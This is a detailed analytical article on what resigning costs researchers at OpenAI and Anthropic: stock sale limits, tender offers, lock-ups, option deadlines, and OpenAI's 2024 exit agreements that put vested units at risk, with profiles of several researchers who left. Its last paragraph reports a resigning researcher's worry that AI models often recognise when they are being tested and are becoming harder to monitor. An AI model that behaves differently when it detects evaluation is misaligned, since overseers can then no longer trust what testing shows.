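Someone who resigns and loses the rest of a retention award still owns their vested stock, which may be worth millions on paper but bring in no cash for a year or more. A colleague who stays may be just as unable to sell, so the wait adds to the cost of resigning only if the company's rules treat leavers worse than current staff.

### Legal and contractual limits on selling

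American securities law treats most employees' shares in a private company as restricted. Employees may sell them to the public only if the company registers the shares with the regulator or an exemption applies, according to *Shares Eligible For Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's guide for companies preparing to list. Companies usually add their own restrictions, commonly requiring their consent to any transfer or reserving the right to buy the shares first at the price an outsider has offered. An employee who finds a buyer may still be unable to complete the sale.

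Most employees of a private company have to wait for a tender offer. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

After a company lists, staff usually can't sell their shares immediately. The banks running the offering ask existing holders to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, which is 180 days at the vast majority of companies, according to Cooley. Many stock plans contain a matching restriction, which covers employees who never signed anything with the banks. The standard wording also forbids hedging against a fall in the share price and pledging shares as security for a loan, so someone with $2 million of locked shares and no savings can't borrow against them.

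Once the lock-up ends, current employees can usually sell only during trading windows, the periods after each set of financial results when the company lets staff trade. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, Anthropic considered a stricter rule before its listing that would make all employees sell through preset plans, which fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance. Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use such plans. No decision was known at the time of the report.

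These trading windows normally don't apply to former employees, although insider-trading law still forbids them to trade on important confidential information. Resigning from a listed company can therefore make vested stock easier to sell.

### Sale rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI could once exclude former employees from its sale rounds, but in June 2024 it changed its policy and promised them the same access as current employees, even if they now worked for a competitor. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that current employees still come first if holders want to sell more stock than investors have agreed to buy, and OpenAI may then cut the amount former employees can sell.

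OpenAI applied this policy in December 2024, when the Japanese investment company SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that about 400 current and former employees were eligible, and that each could offer up to $10 million of vested stock. OpenAI guaranteed current employees the full $10 million but former employees only $2 million. Eligible holders had $2 billion to sell, so if they had all offered as much as they could, the $400 million left unsold would all have belonged to former employees. A former employee with $10 million of vested stock could have had to keep $8 million of it.

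The next round, in October 2025, was much larger. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them sold the new maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion in total, so the other sellers averaged around $8 million each.

The priority for current staff probably made no difference in that round. OpenAI had approved the sale of $10.3 billion of stock, but only about two-thirds of it was sold, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Investors had asked for the higher individual limit, which suggests that they would have bought more if employees had offered more.

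OpenAI's August 2026 buyback valued the company at $852 billion, the same as its March funding round, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

Accounts of the 2025 round differ on who was eligible. Before the sale, Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that current and former employees qualified if they had spent at least two years at the company. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported afterwards that they needed to have held their shares for two years. The 2024 rule, as Goldman described it, also counted time from the date OpenAI issued the stock.

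If the rule counts years of employment, someone who resigns after twenty months can never qualify and has to wait for a listing, but if it counts years since OpenAI issued the stock, the same person qualifies four months after leaving, just as they would have by staying. Two of the three accounts support counting from when the stock was issued, but only OpenAI's documents could settle the question.

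Anthropic also completed a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of stock that investors were reportedly ready to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some expected a better price after a listing. The price did rise. At November's offering price of $83, Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, although the share price rose proportionally less than the company's total value because Anthropic had issued new shares in the meantime.

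### Andrew Ho's locked shares

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI on July 29, 2026, after eight months, to start a company selling training data to AI laboratories rather than in protest. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in vested shares that he could not legally sell until OpenAI went public and the lock-up ended. Ho called the stock a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

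Under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI used until April 2025, Ho would have left with no stock. Better vesting terms gave him the shares but did not make them easier to sell.

Roytburg does not explain why Ho couldn't use a tender offer. The most likely reason is the two-year rule, if OpenAI still applied it in 2026, because Ho fell short of two years however the company counted them. Under that rule, he would have needed to stay, or at least wait, until about the end of 2027 to sell in a tender offer.

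Ho could wait just as long for a listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing in June 2026, but MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation* notes that the August buyback might mean a listing was not imminent. If OpenAI listed at the end of March 2027 with a standard lock-up, he could first sell in late September, fourteen months after leaving.

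Ho also expected the shares to lose value. The day after he left, he advised eligible former colleagues to sell in tender offers because he considered the leading AI companies overvalued. He thought OpenAI's valuation could plausibly fall by half after a listing, which would cost him $350,000, but found it implausible that it would double. His posts drew hundreds of thousands of views, and he could not sell any of his shares when he wrote them.

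### Anthropic's staged lock-up

Anthropic's employees got some cash from its listing on November 19, 2026 much sooner than a standard lock-up would have allowed. The first-day allowance of 10% covered former employees and consultants as well as current staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

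The rest becomes available for sale in stages. The following dates and maximum amounts are from the final prospectus, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that may become sellable |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
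| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The four dates from December to February appear to be for investors and business partners. Cameron's account of the staff terms lists no release dates between the first day and the 2026 results, which will probably come out in February or March 2027. Employees may then sell a further 35%. More shares then become sellable about every two weeks after each earnings report, over roughly a year, until no restrictions remain. MarketWatch doesn't separate employees from other holders in these later releases, so the date when the last employee shares can be sold is less certain than the early dates.

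Under Anthropic's terms, a former employee with 10,000 vested shares could sell 1,000 of them, worth $83,000 at the offering price, on the first day and another 3,500 in early 2027, leaving 5,500 for later. A standard lock-up would have barred all sales until mid-May 2027 and then allowed all 10,000 shares to be sold. Anthropic's terms let the employee raise money to live on sooner, but they may delay the last sales.

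Anthropic put current and former staff in the same group, which could start selling on the first day, so an employee who had resigned in October did not have to wait longer than one who stayed. The amounts they could sell may have differed. A 10% limit of 315 million shares implies total holdings of about 3.15 billion, which is more than all the options and other awards employees held, so the total probably includes unvested stock. If Anthropic calculates each person's 10% in the same way, a current employee with 10,000 vested and 10,000 unvested shares could sell 2,000 on the first day, twice as many as a former colleague with the same vested holding.

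The founders could not use the first-day release, but they sold shares in the offering itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed 23.6 million shares for sale by existing holders. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports a matching total, with each of the seven founders selling 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million apiece. Employees had to sell at the market price, which started at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by the close on November 24. Someone who sold 1,000 shares in the first minutes of trading received about $30,000 more than someone who sold them at that close.

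Employees whose stock stays locked risk a longer fall in its price before they can sell. Pau reported in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, dropped sharply in the six months after its 2026 listing, reducing the value of the shares employees had kept.

### The deadline for exercising options

Unlike shareholders, employees with vested stock options face a deadline when they leave. An employee who stays can usually wait up to ten years to *exercise* an option, which means buying the share, but one who leaves often has only 90 days. The usual deadline follows American tax law, under which one common type of option loses favourable treatment if the holder exercises it more than three months after leaving. Companies can choose a longer deadline, and some start-ups give leavers several years.

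Suppose a researcher leaves a private company with 20,000 vested options. Each gives the right to buy a share for $5, and the shares are now worth $50. Exercising them all costs $100,000. For the ordinary type of option, the tax authorities treat the $900,000 gain as income even though the researcher has sold nothing. At a combined tax rate of 45%, the tax is $405,000.

The researcher therefore needs $505,000 in cash within 90 days to keep stock worth $1 million that they can't sell. With savings of $101,000, they could exercise 4,000 of the options. The other 16,000 would expire, and they would lose $720,000 before tax. If they paid the full $505,000 and the share price then halved, the stock would be worth slightly less than they had paid to keep it.

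Exercising the tax-favoured type of option creates no ordinary income tax, but the holder may still owe the alternative minimum tax, a separate federal tax. On a $900,000 gain, it could be roughly $250,000, due the following spring. The holder may recover some of it in later years but must first find the money to pay it in full.

A colleague who stays can wait to exercise the options until a tender offer or a listing, then sell some of the shares to pay for the rest. The exercise deadline is therefore a cost of leaving, even though the employee has already earned the stock. It is hardest on people with little money outside the company.

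A listing makes it easier to raise the cash to exercise options, but a lock-up can delay share sales. An Anthropic employee exercising 10,000 average-priced options at the time of the offering would have owed about $360,000 in tax, at the same 45% rate, on top of the $29,100 purchase price. Selling 10% of the shares on the first day would have raised about $83,000. Some companies let departing employees hand back part of their shares to cover the price and the tax, so they don't need cash. Anyone planning to resign with a large number of options would benefit from checking for such a provision, and for the exact deadline, before giving notice.

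### When sale limits make leaving more expensive

Suppose two researchers at a private company each own $2 million of vested shares, and neither can sell them until the company goes public. If one resigns and the other stays, both can still sell on the same day at the same price, so the restriction on selling adds nothing to the cost of resigning.

The researcher who resigned may still find the wait harder, because the one who stayed has a salary. With living costs of $10,000 a month and no new job, a fourteen-month wait like the one Ho might face uses up $140,000 of savings. But the forfeiture cost already includes the lost salary, so adding the spent savings would count the same loss twice. The sale limit affects whether a person can afford to resign, because two people may have the same forfeiture cost and only one may have enough savings to cover it.

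Resigning costs more if it shuts a person out of a stock sale. Suppose a researcher has worked at a company for twenty months and holds $3 million in vested stock. In six months, the company will hold a tender offer for anyone who has worked there for two years. If the researcher resigns now, they must keep the stock until the company goes public. If they would accept 20% less to have the money at the earlier date, missing the tender offer costs them $600,000. This gives them a reason to delay resigning, much as an approaching vesting cliff would. If the company instead counts the two years from the date it issued the stock, they can resign now, sell in the same round as their colleagues and lose nothing.

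The same arithmetic applies to the priority for current staff. A former OpenAI employee who wanted to sell $10 million of stock in December 2024 but could sell only $2 million would have been left with $8 million. At a 20% discount, the delay would have cost $1.6 million. Waiting would have been profitable, because OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $500 billion by the next October. But nobody could have counted on that, and someone who needed a house or medical treatment in 2024 might reasonably have preferred the cash.

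Many employees would lose nothing by missing a tender offer, because they don't want to sell. OpenAI staff left billions of dollars of approved stock unsold in 2025, and Anthropic staff sold less than investors wanted to buy in 2026. Employees are most likely to want cash if they think the company is overvalued, as Ho did, or if they need savings to live on while they look for lower-paid work. Someone resigning in protest could easily be in both positions.

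Sale limits also leave critics holding stock that their own criticism could devalue, though one person's criticism would have to lower the company's value sharply to cost them much. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would erase about $8.5 billion, but someone with Ho's holding would lose only $7,000. The August buyback went ahead at the March valuation less than two weeks after Ho's posts, although OpenAI had probably set the price before he wrote them.

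A critic who still holds stock in the company can lose money if their campaign succeeds. Suppose a former researcher with $20 million of locked stock persuades a government to restrict the company's most profitable systems, and the company's value falls by 30%. The researcher would lose $6 million. A current employee who campaigned for the same restriction would lose as much on an equal vested holding, plus more on any unvested stock. Leaving therefore reduces a critic's exposure to the share price, even when they can't sell.

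Once the lock-up ends, a former employee of a listed company can avoid the conflict by selling their shares before speaking, but selling while they know something damaging that the public doesn't could amount to insider trading. During the lock-up, they can neither sell nor hedge their remaining shares. A researcher who left Anthropic when it listed and wanted to criticise it immediately would have had to do so while still holding at least nine-tenths of their stock.

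## Exit agreements that put vested stock at risk

People who criticise a former employer don't normally risk losing their vested stock, though its value may fall. OpenAI was an exception until May 2024. It asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested stock. Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox that month and then published the documents.

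A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise a company, even truthfully. Companies often buy this promise with severance pay, so a departing employee who refuses to sign gives up the extra money but keeps everything already earned. OpenAI offered no extra money and instead threatened to take back vested stock, which Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox was "egregious and unusual".

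### How the documents worked

The threat was based on terms that employees had accepted long before they left. OpenAI paid them in profit participation units, and each grant agreement required anyone leaving to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units. Few recruits would have been alarmed by this, because a release of claims usually means giving up the right to sue over past events.

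When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter repeating the 60-day rule. The release that followed went much further than a waiver of lawsuits. The version in OpenAI (2024), a redacted copy of that year's exit papers, had these main terms:

- The employee would never make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- The employee would keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or immediate family.
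- The employee would give up legal claims connected with the job, including claims of retaliation for whistleblowing.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the employee's units as well as damages and legal fees.
- In return, the employee would keep the units that had already vested.

The release became void if the employee did not sign within seven days, even though the grant terms allowed 60. Vox found this deadline in two cases. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative repeated the seven-day requirement. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". They had a week to find a lawyer and decide what to do about stock that might make up most of their savings. The secrecy clause prevented former colleagues from warning them what to expect.

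One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign the first version. OpenAI then sent new papers in which it threatened to exclude him from future tender offers instead of cancelling his units. He would have kept the units but lost the only practical way to sell them while OpenAI remained private.

OpenAI had other powers over vested units. The governing documents of the company that held employees' units allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and to decide who could take part in sales. According to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI #8* (2024), OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". This worried former employees because they had told the tax authorities that each grant had a fair market value of $0 when they received it. OpenAI would have struggled to defend that price in a buyout years later, when outside investors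 were paying far more.

| Event | What OpenAI's documents allowed it to do | What OpenAI had said or done by mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaver does not sign within 60 days | Cancel the vested units | Promised not to cancel them |
| A leaver signs, then criticises OpenAI | Recover the units, plus damages and legal fees | Released most former staff from the promise not to criticise |
| OpenAI dismisses an employee | Reduce the vested units to zero | Withdrew a clause covering dismissal for "cause" |
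| OpenAI holds a tender offer | Exclude any holder | Promised former staff the same access as current staff |
| OpenAI wants a former employee's units | Buy them at "fair market value" | Stated that it had never forced a sale at $0 |

### The cost of refusing to sign

Pay from the next job can't make up for lost vested stock, because the employee has already earned that stock. A researcher who lost $2 million of vested units would be $2 million poorer than if they had kept them, whatever the next employer paid.

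OpenAI might not have carried out the threat. If the researcher thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would, refusing to sign had an expected cost of $500,000. Someone with most of their savings in the units might reasonably have given the threat more weight than that.

An employee who resigned and signed the release kept every vested unit, so the documents did not make it more expensive to leave OpenAI. They could, however, make it very expensive to criticise the company afterwards. Someone leaving for family reasons might have signed readily because they had no criticism to make, then regretted it years later when the company did something they thought dangerous.

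### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose work included forecasting AI progress. In 2023, he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and told his team in an email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

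OpenAI then asked him to sign the release. He described his decision in a public statement in June, which *OpenAI #8* reproduces. The paperwork and his exchanges with the company had made clear that he would lose his vested stock after 60 days if he refused. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign, and the company accepted his answer.

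Kokotajlo wrote in a forum discussion that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He also admitted he was "a bit scared of media attention". simeon_c, who wanted funders to compensate Kokotajlo, had started the discussion. Even after refusing to sign, Kokotajlo couldn't reveal company secrets, because he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

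In the same discussion, Kokotajlo estimated that the stock was "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to another user that this was a share of the family's total wealth including the stock, so for every $85 of stock he had given up, they had $15 left. One commenter had assumed that he meant unvested stock, since refusing to sign an exit agreement doesn't usually cost anyone vested stock. The commenter later corrected this and called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

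A June 2024 New York Times story, republished by the NZ Herald, valued Daniel Kokotajlo's vested stock at roughly $1.7 million. If the stock made up 85% of his family's wealth, as estimated, the family had about $300,000 in other wealth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the stock at approximately $2 million, which could be a rounded figure or a different valuation. It also matches the family's total wealth as implied by the other two figures.

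Kokotajlo was prepared to lose all of this stock, but he almost certainly kept it. On May 23, 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel any former employee's vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. He had resigned in April, so his 60 days to sign had not run out. *OpenAI #8* reports second-hand that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented him without charge, later referred to the "restoration" of his equity, which fits the company's promise.

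He did not end up losing $1.7 million, but his decision was no less costly when he made it, because he refused before Vox had published the documents and before OpenAI had promised anyone anything. *OpenAI Exodus*, published in May 2024, stated that he had given up his equity, which was a fair description for only a few days.

Kokotajlo did lose his unvested stock, though this loss has received much less attention. Suppose he had a single standard four-year grant, had sold none of it, and held vested units worth $1.7 million. He would have had between 21 and 32 months of vesting left, depending on when in 2022 he joined, and his unvested units would have been worth about $1.3 million to $3.4 million. His actual grant terms are not public, and his net loss would also depend on what he earned next. The May promise covered only vested units, so it did not reduce this loss.

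### Aschenbrenner, Saunders and Hilton

Leopold Aschenbrenner refused a similar agreement after OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. In an interview published as Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he said OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said it also told him that he was being dismissed, rather than warned, because he had already received a warning over a security memo he shared with the board. OpenAI later denied that raising the security concerns led to his dismissal.

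Aschenbrenner had not quite reached his vesting cliff, so he had no vested stock to lose, but OpenAI offered him stock worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed the exit agreement. He declined. He thought it was "pretty rough" to make employees sign to keep vested stock, but acknowledged that a severance agreement might be different. OpenAI's offer to him was closer to severance, because he would not otherwise have received the stock.

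Aschenbrenner's refusal probably cost him more than Kokotajlo's did, because OpenAI's later promise protected vested units and Aschenbrenner had none. Neither his own account nor *OpenAI #8* mentions the company offering him the stock again without conditions. *OpenAI #8* suggests that OpenAI may have timed the dismissal to gain leverage over him, but the only evidence it gives is how close he was to his vesting cliff.

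William Saunders, an engineer on a team researching how to control highly capable AI systems, resigned from OpenAI on February 15, 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that he announced this on the forum LessWrong and replied "no comment" when someone asked why. In June, after OpenAI had begun releasing former staff, he told the New York Times that he had not signed up for putting things out into the world and fixing them afterwards.

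Signing the release would explain the change, but neither Saunders's reply nor his later criticism proves that he signed it. He quoted the company's email to former staff, which began "If you executed the Agreement", but did not say in that comment whether he had. He may also have stayed silent in February because of ordinary confidentiality obligations or to avoid publicity.

Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, confirmed in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) that he had been subject to one of the company's agreements "until recently". He also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI. He called the company's conduct highly inappropriate but doubted that the clause had silenced everyone who signed. He argued that enforcing it would have looked so bad for OpenAI that its main effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and that some might never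 have noticed the clause.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and became head of research at the AI evaluation group METR, supports Hilton's point. She signed the release and later sold all her OpenAI stock to avoid a conflict of interest. She recalled in the same discussion that it had probably never occurred to her that the company could take back the stock or stop her selling it, and that fear of a financial penalty had not affected her decisions. Signing may still have influenced her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

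### Altman's apology and the signed documents

Altman apologised on May 18, 2024, the day after Vox's first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock and would not do so even if people refused to sign an exit agreement. He added that he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for its not being noticed sooner.

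Piper published a second story four days after the apology. It reported that Altman had signed, in three places, the governing documents dated April 10, 2023, that gave OpenAI its powers over employees' units. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter containing the 60-day rule, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to read the clauses, but it doesn't prove that he did, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted. Piper asked how he could have signed documents containing the clauses without knowing about them, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon's explanation is more questionable, because the letter he signed stated the 60-day rule in one plain sentence.

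The claim that OpenAI had never taken back vested stock may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless. A company has no reason to cancel anyone's stock if people sign when asked and then keep quiet, and Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from earlier promises not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

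### How many people OpenAI released

OpenAI confirmed only that it was releasing a "majority" of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Soon afterwards, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It asked former staff who were free to speak to say so publicly, so that the silence of anyone still bound would be more noticeable.

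Five out of 500 is a poor estimate of how many people OpenAI released, because many had reasons to keep quiet about it. Hilton suggested that some didn't want to be publicly linked to the controversy or to criticise their old employer. Others may have worried about breaching the secrecy clause. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from the promise not to criticise the company but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He didn't feel free to mention the release until he had asked for and received OpenAI's permission.

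Piper had better evidence from about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the announcement, all of whom later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others told her the same. She knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and did not receive an email, except people with mutual agreements. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive one, but could get a release by asking. Her contacts were not a random sample, and someone still bound might have been afraid to contact a reporter. Even so, her account makes it likely that OpenAI released most of the people who had signed.

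The emails left some doubt about whether the release was binding. Saunders quoted a version in which OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. Barnes pointed out that the original contract required both sides to sign any change, and OpenAI had only sent her an email. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI break a written assurance that former employees had relied on, but a former employee would have to pay for a legal dispute to find out.

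The exception for mutual agreements may have left some very senior people bound. Piper believed it covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic. Their criticism of OpenAI would have carried more weight than most, although Anthropic's founders, as direct competitors, had other reasons to be careful about voicing it.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, which it included by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024, after other users had raised the matter. He wrote that the company had never linked the terms to vested stock, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

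An employee who resigned from Anthropic without severance would therefore normally have had nothing to sign, at least in the United States. Someone who declined a severance offer lost the severance but kept their vested stock.

Anthropic had kept some of the agreements secret, however. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it, and expressed regret that some contracts had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence, though Anthropic had since released him. Until then, outsiders had no way of knowing that a contract might explain Nanda's silence about Anthropic.

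### Legal limits on exit agreements

Several laws would have made OpenAI's release hard to enforce in full. The most basic objection is that contract law generally requires each side to give the other something new, and OpenAI offered employees only the units they had already earned. OpenAI could reply that the grant agreements had always made those units conditional on signing a release. But employees who agreed to sign a release of claims did not obviously agree to lifelong silence as well.

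A contributor to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* noted that OpenAI could have strengthened its position by adding a benefit, such as its own promise not to criticise the employee. Mutual agreements like those OpenAI left in force may therefore be harder to challenge than the standard one. Barnes wrote that she had received legal advice that the whole standard agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Lessig, who by June was representing 15 former employees, told Gazetteer SF that he was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit.

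Federal labour law offered some protection. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements (IT Brew, *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs*, 2024), but its decision did not cover supervisors. A senior researcher who managed a team might therefore have had less protection than the people they managed.

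Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede reports of possible securities violations to SEC staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that let employees contact regulators but made them give up any whistleblower award. The same month, it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million, partly because the firm withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaints with government agencies.

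Like Monolith's agreements, OpenAI's release allowed former employees to give information to government agencies but required them to waive money from the resulting claims. An SEC award can be worth 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, so an employee might have given up between $2 million and $6 million on a $20 million penalty. OpenAI could have argued that one of its two waivers did not cover SEC awards, because it applied only to money from the company and the SEC pays awards from its own fund, but the other waiver was broader. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements.

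California law also restricts exit agreements. Since 2022, employers there may not ask departing staff to sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. They must also tell departing employees that they have the right to consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that minimum. But a non-disparagement clause must also include a sentence saying that the employee may discuss unlawful acts, and the published release had no such sentence, though it did mention disclosures of sexual harassment and a few other protected rights.

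Another California law voids a release that an employer requires before paying wages it already owes. A former employee could argue that vested units are wages because they are pay for completed work. OpenAI could answer that the units are an investment interest with its own conditions. Courts have not settled how this rule applies to awards like OpenAI's.

Most of these protections are limited because whistleblower laws typically cover only reports of illegal conduct, as Lessig pointed out to the New York Times. A researcher may think that a company is training a dangerous system without breaking any law. Contract law can still make a promise of silence unenforceable in that case, but the researcher might have to win an arbitration first, and OpenAI's release made the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

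Fear of bad publicity doesn't always stop companies from enforcing these promises. In March 2025, an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting a memoir critical of the company, after Meta invoked a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. That dispute did not concern vested stock or AI safety.

### Exit terms in 2025 and 2026

California narrowed the gap for some AI employees with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful AI models may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities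 and people inside the company with the power to act, but not public statements. An engineer on a product team who resigned and wrote a critical article would have to rely on older laws.

OpenAI's May 2024 promises still appear to be the best public guide to how it treats leavers' vested stock. Two former employees criticised the industry in 2026 while still holding OpenAI stock. Andrew Ho called the leading AI companies overvalued the day after he left. Jacob Coxon, who still held OpenAI stock according to Mills, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Neither is known to have received a threat to his stock, which is consistent with OpenAI's promises. But neither had published confidential documents or campaigned specifically against OpenAI, which would be a harder test.

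Coxon's resignation reveals little about how Anthropic treats vested stock, because he left before any of his had vested. In October 2024, the company issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. In it, the company promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let anyone who signed such a clause disclose it. A company can rewrite its own policy, so an employee would be safer with the same promise in a signed contract.

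A public listing removes one of the threats OpenAI used in 2024, exclusion from tender offers, because a listed company can't shut former employees out of the stock market. Anyone leaving OpenAI or Anthropic would be wise to check their grant agreement as well as the exit papers, since OpenAI put the 60-day condition in the documents employees accepted when they received their stock.

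## Researchers who resigned and what giving up stock proves

Since OpenAI's promises of May 2024, a researcher who resigns in protest mostly loses stock that hasn't vested. Outsiders sometimes treat even that loss as proof that the researcher's concern is sincere, reasoning that nobody would give up so much money otherwise. The strength of this inference depends on details that seldom become public, such as how soon the next stock would have vested and how much money the person already had. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, disclosed more of these details than most.

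### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The story's headline mistakenly gives him three years at Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and the three years cover his research at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

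Coxon described his finances to Mills the next day. He left Anthropic two months before reaching its six-month vesting cliff, so he received none of its stock. He kept the stock he had earned at OpenAI, his previous employer. The value of the Anthropic grant and the size of his OpenAI holding are undisclosed.

The phrase "gave up his equity" in Mills's headline combines two quite different losses. The first instalment of Coxon's grant was two months away, while the rest would have taken years of further work. If the grant vested evenly over four years, as a standard one does, Coxon had done a twelfth of the work required for it when he resigned. By staying two more months, he would have received an eighth of the grant, three times as much stock as two months' work ordinarily earns. The other seven-eighths would have required another three and a half years at the company.

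Giving up the instalment he nearly reached is better evidence of his motives than giving up the later stock, which anyone who quits after four months loses, even if they simply dislike the job. Someone who disliked the job but had no strong objection to the company would have had a good reason to stay until November.

The vesting date he missed was also close to Anthropic's public offering. It fell two months after his resignation, in roughly the second week of November, and the shares began trading on November 19. If the instalment had vested by then, he could have sold a tenth of it on the first day under the staff terms. Coxon could have known in September that a listing was coming, because both Anthropic and OpenAI were openly preparing for one, but he couldn't have known the share price. He passed up a good chance of owning stock in a listed company within weeks of earning it.

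He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would start cutting corners. He also worried that AI models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they often recognise when someone is testing them.

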